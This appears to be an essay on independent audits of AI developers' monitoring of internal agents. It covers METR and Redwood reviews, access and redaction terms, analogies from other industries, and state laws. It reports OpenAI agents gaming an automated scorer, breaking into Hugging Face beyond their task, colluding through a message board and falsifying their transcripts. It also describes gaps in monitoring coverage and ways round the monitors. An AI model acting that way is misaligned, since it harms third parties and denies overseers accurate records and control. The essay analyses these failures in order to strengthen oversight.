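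METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI on 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Over three weeks, the researchers tried to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether agents could disable or get around the monitoring. They had access to internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff. CNA reports that they worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. AI companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes that the attackers got no sensitive information.

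Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack overlapped with that pilot. It began as a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the three researchers back twice to look at more data, and they worked on the premises for six days in total.

| Review | Duration and team | Access | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' internal agents | 16 February to 16 March; METR | The best internal models, with raw reasoning; non-public information about use and monitoring | A full report, without the non-public details that companies removed |
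| Anthropic's monitoring | Three weeks in March; one METR researcher | Substantial access to the relevant systems; staff to question | A summary; Anthropic received the full 26-page report |
| OpenAI's monitoring | 21 July to 11 August; one researcher each from METR and Redwood | Internal code and documentation; some technical staff | A broad summary; OpenAI received the full 61-page report |
| The Hugging Face attack | Six days between 29 July and 16 August; two METR researchers and one from Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning; 1.2 million entries from the message board; conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | A detailed report, with some redactions |

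All four reviews relied on METR's staff, and on METR staying on good terms with the companies. If METR's methods have a blind spot, all four may share it, so their findings should count for less than the same findings from four unconnected teams.

### What insiders could see

The most useful figure from these reviews is an estimate of how much agent traffic could be monitored. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports the two researchers' estimate that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. Testing a model from outside could not have produced this estimate, because it depends on how the company has connected its own tools. OpenAI's claim to monitor "most" deployment settings was consistent with the estimate but less informative, since "most" could mean anything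 over half.

Eligible traffic is traffic the monitor could have read, so the share it did read may have been lower. In the running example, a gap of 6% to 25% would leave 60,000 to 250,000 sessions a month unmonitored. If harmful sessions were spread evenly, about one or two of the ten harmful sessions would usually be among them. An agent that knew where the gap was could put all ten there. Even two researchers who could read the code could only narrow the figure to a range 19 percentage points wide, which suggests that OpenAI's coverage was hard for anyone to measure.

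The two researchers also found several weaknesses that a model's answers to test questions could not have revealed. Besides the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitor, they found a way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get past their restrictions and two settings that could turn monitoring off for new agents. Finding a weakness does not show that any agent has exploited it, so an auditor who finds one should next search the logs for agents that have.

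The exercise at Anthropic also uncovered new vulnerabilities. METR judged that the company's monitoring would very likely catch some attacks within days or weeks, but not all of them. OpenAI took roughly that long to discover its two breaches, which is far longer than the half-hour targets in its rules or the minutes an agent would need to copy a password.

4o4-ai's *Red-teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems* reports that Anthropic has since patched some of the vulnerabilities. METR said that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had published a review of that report two weeks earlier, so it was already familiar with its claims. The exercise also produced transcripts of covert attacks, which Anthropic can run through later versions of its monitor. Because an outsider devised the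 attacks, they are a better test than cases written by the team that built the monitor, at least until the team tunes the monitor to catch them.

The four-company report drew a more general conclusion, in which METR believed that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. Testing a model can show much of what it can do, but its opportunity depends on what the company restricts and monitors, and METR had to get much of that information from the companies. METR's evidence about opportunity was stronger at Anthropic than at Google, Meta or OpenAI, because Anthropic was the only one where it could also draw on an outsider's attempt to defeat the monitoring.

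METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. Less than four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were organising an attack on another company. This does not quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment because OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but no human had authorised what they did together.

Wijk and colleagues could also explain why the agents attacked, because they had the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for a way to cheat the automated scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the others. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents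 were trying to fool.

The reasoning also changes how to interpret the agents' attempts to falsify their own transcripts. Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain such an attempt, the agent was trying to deceive the scorer, not the company's staff. Someone who saw only the falsified entries might well have concluded that the agents were hiding from human oversight. The motive matters for predicting what the agents would do next, but a falsified transcript misleads human reviewers whatever the motive.

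A test of one model working alone could not have revealed any of this. The message board existed because thousands of agents ran at the same time on shared infrastructure, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Together they achieved things that the investigators think even a long-lived agent of similar ability would not have managed alone. Outside testers who can only access a single model through an external interface are unlikely to find failures of this kind.

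### Whether the records could be trusted

Before Wijk and colleagues could rely on the transcripts, they had to work out how much was missing or false. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they believed that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. By the rule of three, even matching all 100 messages would support a figure of only about 97%, so the sample was just big enough for the claim.

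Most transcripts had small pieces missing, so the investigators could see a little over 90% of board activity. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these falsifications were small, obvious experiments. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good forgery would be hard to find. In Gans and Holden's model, random checks deter misconduct only if the evidence survives attempts to hide it. Most of the evidence at OpenAI seems to have survived, though nobody can say exactly how much was lost.

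The transcripts also did not include the time of each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them during their second visit. A developer that wants to prove how fast its staff could have stopped an agent should record those times from the start.

OpenAI's choice of data affected what the investigators could learn. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample overrepresents agents that took part in the attack, so it reveals little about those that saw the board and stayed out. For the third visit, OpenAI also provided almost 1,200 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board in any way, including some transcripts the investigators already had.

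The extra time let the investigators correct mistakes. They had first assumed that a term in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. If they had published after the planned two days, their account would have misdescribed one of the main organisers.

The investigators still had to take some things on trust. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either. Without it, they could not test their explanation by rerunning the agents under different conditions. An audit at the moderate level of Brundage and colleagues' scale takes much the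 same things on trust.

The investigators also had to trust AI because there was too much material for them to read it all themselves. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had been only that long, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to have AI agents do most of the reading. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire audit at their lowest level to cost about the same amount.

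Those reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators warned that their report might therefore be too charitable about the agents' deceptions or exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

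A model that tends to excuse a certain kind of misconduct may commit it as an agent and then overlook it as an investigator, which is a potential common-cause failure. An auditor could reduce this risk by having an unrelated model read the same transcripts and comparing the results. The people who ran the investigation stand by their use of AI because they believe work on this scale would have been completely infeasible without it in the time they had.

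### What the companies could keep out

To encourage companies to take part, METR let any company in its four-company exercise leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company withdrew after seeing its private report. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published results will look better than those of all the companies that took part.

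The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR regards as an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It disclosed all of this and said that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. One reader replied to METR that an evaluator needs its relationship with a company more than the company needs to be evaluated.

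The terms for public disclosure were tighter at OpenAI. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their summary of the monitoring pilot, though they expect more openness in future. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* notes that the two groups never intended the pilot to give the public a full view of OpenAI's monitoring. The system had vulnerabilities in July, and the researchers have not checked OpenAI's repairs, so the public has only OpenAI's word that they worked.

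In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked them with special brackets so readers can tell them from quotations.

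Some critics argue that this investigation was not independent, because OpenAI controlled the text, the data and any future invitation, yet could still present the result to the public as outside scrutiny. The investigators conceded part of the point. They wrote that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and METR took no payment apart from the free credits.

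The critics are right that the subject of an independent investigation does not normally get to edit the report. But this report contains a great deal that OpenAI had no obvious reason to want published, including that hundreds of its agents joined an attack that looked criminal and that its own records contained falsified entries. Because OpenAI had the right to redact the report, the claims that embarrass it are fairly safe to believe. However, a reader who finds nothing in the report about some danger cannot conclude that the investigators found nothing. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they flagged, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, which is reassuring if one trusts their judgment of importance. One of the flagged redactions concerns how OpenAI trained and used the model behind most of the attack.

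The agreed scope probably limited what the public learned more than the redactions did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had said in late July that a thorough investigation of such an incident should examine which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first investigation would give people basic facts sooner.

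The day after METR published that proposal, it agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six resembled METR's own. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It had, since an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to attack in the permitted way. The question was reasonable, though its answer is also the least damaging to OpenAI.

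The agreement excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, any wider pattern of similar incidents, and how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies worked. It also excluded the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues could therefore explain in detail why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but their remit did not cover why OpenAI took nine days to find out.

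## Who the auditor is, what it may see and what it may publish

OpenAI chose the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, agreed on the questions with them and could redact what they wrote. Firms in many industries pick their own inspectors on similar terms, and economists have measured how this affects the inspectors' honesty.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. A random half kept the usual arrangement.

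For the other half, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate that covered the cost of proper measurements and left a modest profit. Engineers then repeated a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers' measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

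A clean report was therefore almost no evidence that a plant was within the limit. Out of every 100 plants, 59 would be over the limit and auditors would report seven, so at least 52 of the 93 plants with clean reports would be over it. That is 56%, only slightly below the 59% rate among all plants.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the pollution limit. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules during the same period and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the problem was mostly the terms of the job.

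The plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. An AI evaluator that refuses its client's money has adopted only one of those changes and can't assume it will get the full effect. It also helped that chimney emissions can be measured against a legal limit. A second team can easily repeat that measurement, but it can repeat an audit of an AI monitor only if the developer gives it access.

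### Enron and Volkswagen

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived without it, but Enron was the whole job of the Houston team that did the work. In early 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Andersen also took one of its accounting experts off Enron matters after he objected to some of the company's methods and Enron complained about him. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

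Besides the fees, Andersen had other ties to Enron. Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked for Andersen, and Andersen had taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. The US Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors, but the same law requires a committee of the board, rather than managers, to hire them. It also makes members of an audit team wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client.

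Arthur Andersen might have caught Enron's fraud if it had had no financial interest in the company, but financial independence would not have helped testers catch Volkswagen. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests, using clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on laboratory rollers. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during a test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed.

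Volkswagen did not pay the American regulators who approved its diesel cars, but it knew their test in advance. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the excess emissions by driving the cars with measuring equipment in the boot. One model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the code that detected emissions tests, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Outside researchers could also hire a Volkswagen and test it on the road, but the public has no access to a developer's internal agents or the monitor that watches them. Anyone who wants to observe them in ordinary use needs the developer's permission.

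### Who pays AI evaluators

METR avoids the most obvious of Andersen's problems. It is funded by donations and takes no compensation for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, among METR's donors.

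METR does accept help in kind. According to its *Featured Research* page, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (computing credit for running their models), which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer can't threaten to cut METR's fees, but it could decline to invite METR back.

There is some evidence that METR does not soften its verdicts to protect its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for its longest review yet. This is encouraging about both organizations, but another developer might have reacted differently, and outsiders would not necessarily hear about it if a developer didn't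 invite METR back.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic is arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also committed at least a billion dollars each to developing new safeguards. Congress banned auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for the companies they audit because of ties like this one. Even if Faculty's staff are honest, outsiders cannot tell whether a favourable report reflects the models or the partnership.

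According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz reasonably takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives. Still, an evaluator has a reason besides fees to stay on good terms with a client that might one day buy it.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists the four requirements in Anthropic's published standard for evaluators: deep expertise, real independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Independence means owning no stake in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Even METR might have trouble meeting the operational requirement if Anthropic applied it strictly, because METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's laptops, offices and systems.

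### A small field

Random assignment only works if there are enough auditors to draw from. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of the three tiers that Anthropic set up in October 2026, so a lottery for that tier would pick METR every time. METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. If it stopped operating or lost its reputation, both companies would lose an important outside check.

TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* featured METR when it was a 20-person organisation that had recently separated from its parent charity, the Alignment Research Center. METR now has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their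 time keeping up with the paperwork. Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The comparison is unflattering to Anthropic because, as Krell pointed out, large banks have teams of resident examiners with rotating staff.

Krell is right about a complete audit, but a small team can still answer a narrow question. Two researchers, for example, took three weeks to estimate how much of OpenAI's agent traffic was eligible for monitoring.

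In a small field, people also know one another and move between AI companies and the organizations that audit them. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she left in 2022 and founded METR. She told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so a former employee isn't necessarily sympathetic to the company. Former employees also know where to look for problems. But they may have friends inside, and those who still own shares have a financial stake in the company's reputation. That concern is more pressing now that Anthropic is preparing to go public. A compulsory waiting period like the one for accountants would reduce some of these conflicts, but it would also shrink a field that already has too few people.

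Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that experts see this as a threat to independence. Some critics quoted by Tom's Hardware argue that only governments should regulate AI companies, because private auditors will end up with the same conflicts of interest as accountants. The Gujarat results are evidence against the strongest version of that argument, because the auditors there were still private firms and became much more honest once the plants they audited stopped choosing and paying them.

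Re-checking is the part of the Gujarat package that AI companies could copy most easily. Suppose an auditor reports that the monitor in the running example flagged all 300 planted sessions, and a second team repeats a random 60 of them. If the first auditor had misreported just 15 of the 300, the second team would find at least one of those 15 more than 95% of the time. The first auditor must not choose the second team or be able to predict which team it will be. The second team also needs the same access as the first auditor, which neither company has so far offered to a second evaluator for this purpose.

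### What evaluators can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about the model, and time. A company can be generous with one of these while withholding another.

Access to the model has three grades. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access is complete and lets evaluators train the model further. In the UK government's game, auditors restored a sandbagging model's hidden ability by training it, which black-box access would not have allowed.

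Access to information covers details of the training data, the company's own test results and how its safeguards work. Without it, evaluators may not know that the version they are testing has different filters from the one in use. The time evaluators get ranges from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

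Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with significantly greater abilities.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a very large jump in abilities or when the decision to release depends on the result.

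These levels describe what evaluators can access, whereas the AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Good access makes high confidence possible, but an audit can still fall short of it if evaluators use that access poorly.

More access should make evaluators less likely to miss a danger and, by giving them time to repeat their tests, less likely to report one that isn't there. A company that believes its system is sound can therefore benefit from a longer visit. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack corrected a serious misunderstanding only on their third visit.

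The scheme was made for testing what a model can do, and the priorities are different when auditing an oversight system. In the running example, a rota and billing records might be more useful to the auditor than the model's internals. Even with white-box access to the agents' model, she could be unable to check coverage, because she would need login records and computing bills to find the sessions that never reached the monitor. She would also need to stay long enough to see a weekend shift.

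Companies have reasons to be careful about outside testing. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could leak security weaknesses, and that those who work for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Outside testing has already led to some harm, when Anthropic's models broke into real organisations from test environments that third parties ran. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices, as described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

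Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, on-site document rooms and logs of every file an evaluator opens. According to Clubic, Anthropic already keeps the embedded team's work separate, so that even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see it.

That team still doesn't automatically see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models (the basic design of the networks). Customer data may matter little to an audit of internal agents, but architecture could matter a lot. Many monitors read an agent's written reasoning, and a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that nobody can read. Anthropic fears leaks through evaluators who also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share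 architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

### What evaluators can publish

In the week before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published the conditions it thinks developers should accept. OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November.

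| Terms | What evaluators can see | Who decides what they publish | What they can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Enough for a narrow investigation, such as one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic has to approve publication | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | The evaluator, subject to redactions | Can challenge them publicly |
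| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, apart from the excluded categories; staff may talk to METR as they would to colleagues | METR, subject to redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | Can challenge them publicly without revealing the content |
| OpenAI's agreement with Apollo | Selected models and saved training versions, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, and researchers who can explain them | Apollo, but OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions; remarks by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Can explain how redactions affect the conclusions, and can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm a remark |
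| METR's proposed conditions | Includes private interviews with staff | Publication should be timely | Evaluators should be open about redactions and limits on access |

The biggest difference is between approval and redaction. A company that must approve a report can keep the public from learning it exists, while one that can only redact it leaves visible gaps that readers can ask about. Because SecureBio needs approval to publish, its favourable reviews are weaker evidence than METR's would be, even if its work is just as good. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the current review.

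OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove something simply because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind an unfavourable finding. Most evidence about an internal oversight system is confidential. If it were removed, readers would have the finding and Apollo's description of how much the redaction matters.

The rule on staff interviews is harder to judge. Suppose a reviewer at OpenAI tells Apollo that nobody was on call for three weekends. Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof, for instance in the rota, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. The rule protects OpenAI against employees who are mistaken or repeating gossip, but it also gives the company control over the evidence most likely to contradict its written procedures. Apollo's right to report a refusal is a useful safeguard, since a refusal would make readers suspicious. However, asking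 for confirmation could reveal to managers which employee had talked. METR's condition that interviews be private would help, provided the company can't work out from the question who said what.

OpenAI's four agreements give each assessor the access its evaluation needs. For METR's first assessment, this includes samples of records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The new agreements may still be a step towards fuller access.

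### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much a redaction right can matter even when the evaluator has excellent access. The study examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It isn't an audit of Anthropic's oversight system, but its findings bear on such an audit because, if models improve twice as fast, tests of the monitor that watches them go out of date sooner.

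METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work in total. The team held about 15 interviews and saw data on computing power, staff numbers, the use of AI and the scores of unreleased models. This work began before the October agreement on embedded evaluators, which limits redactions to particular categories. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

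METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. It estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

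The interval covers only uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR's two possible explanations for that lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

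The cause of the speed-up is less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and individual productivity is not the same as the company's productivity. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but said it was not confident in that conclusion, having changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as more information came in.

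### What Anthropic took out

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It used that right well, publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says that the table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

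Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, which would make the danger worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had got the trade-off right.

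The safety argument for the redactions is plausible, because a public description of a much faster way to train models would help every competitor, including the careless ones. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business shortly before it sells shares to the public, and an outsider can't tell which reason decided any particular case. An audit of an oversight system would raise a similar problem. A published list of a monitor's blind spots could help an attacker, and might end up in the training data of the agents the monitor watches.

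Neither reason prevents Anthropic from showing the evidence to someone who isn't a competitor. A second evaluator or a government institute could read METR's private material under the same restrictions and publish its own estimate. A second estimate would be especially useful here because METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, and the figure of two is the view of most of those who worked on the project.

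### What a reader can still conclude

The finding that progress has sped up is fairly secure. METR's different methods all produced acceleration factors above one, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. These sources aren't independent of one another, since nearly all the data came from Anthropic, but outsiders can at least compare the released models' scores with the published trend.

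A reader has to take more on trust to accept that AI is the main cause. The forecast about bottlenecks deserves little weight because METR is unsure of it and Anthropic has removed the analysis behind it. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal for a question this serious.

The headline figure is less clearly an admission against the company's interests than the embarrassing findings in the Hugging Face report were. Rapid progress may please investors, even though it is alarming and also awkward after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down.

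The strongest argument for having had METR there is the difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in the public version but put it at less than double. The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

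Although the public wording wasn't false, a reader of the public report could hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to the line, and testing the released models would not have revealed the difference between the two versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger study, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

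## What governments accept as proof

METR learned what was in the private version of Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic gave it access. Some governments have begun to require developers to give outsiders access, but the rules so far let developers choose their own auditors and often let them decide how much of the report the state sees.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for severe risks, including loss of control, before releasing it in the EU. The developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for an evaluator, for instance through a public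 call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint one. Because so few evaluators are available, developers might often be able to use the second exception. The EU's AI Office receives the developer's full report on the model and can fine companies that breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, these tests apply to models that developers plan to release, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

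Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits from 2028 for developers with revenue above $500 million. Each developer must write a safety framework covering ten matters, including the risks of using its models internally, such as a model getting around oversight. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with this part of the Act, which includes following its own framework.

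The Act does not say how good a monitor has to be. The developer in the running example could promise that its staff will read 50 flags a week. An auditor who confirmed that they did could report compliance, even if all ten harmful sessions were among the flags nobody read.

Illinois auditors can see unredacted material, although the developer may make them work on its premises and restrict their notes. The state gets only a redacted copy of the audit report. The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, but does not require the developer to provide one. A developer commits an offence if it fails to follow the framework, but not merely by receiving a bad report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same maximum penalties apply to skipping the audit, so a first offence might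 cost no more than a moderate-assurance audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $1 million or more.

Developers in Illinois will also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Arguably they did, since the investigators thought the agents falsified their transcripts to fool an automated scorer.

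California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations will report their methods and finances to the state, but not the results for each client. Developers have some reason to use them, because a court can consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, though the audit does not settle the case.

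The other law creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), and the state can deregister those who break the rules. The auditor gives the report to the company. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

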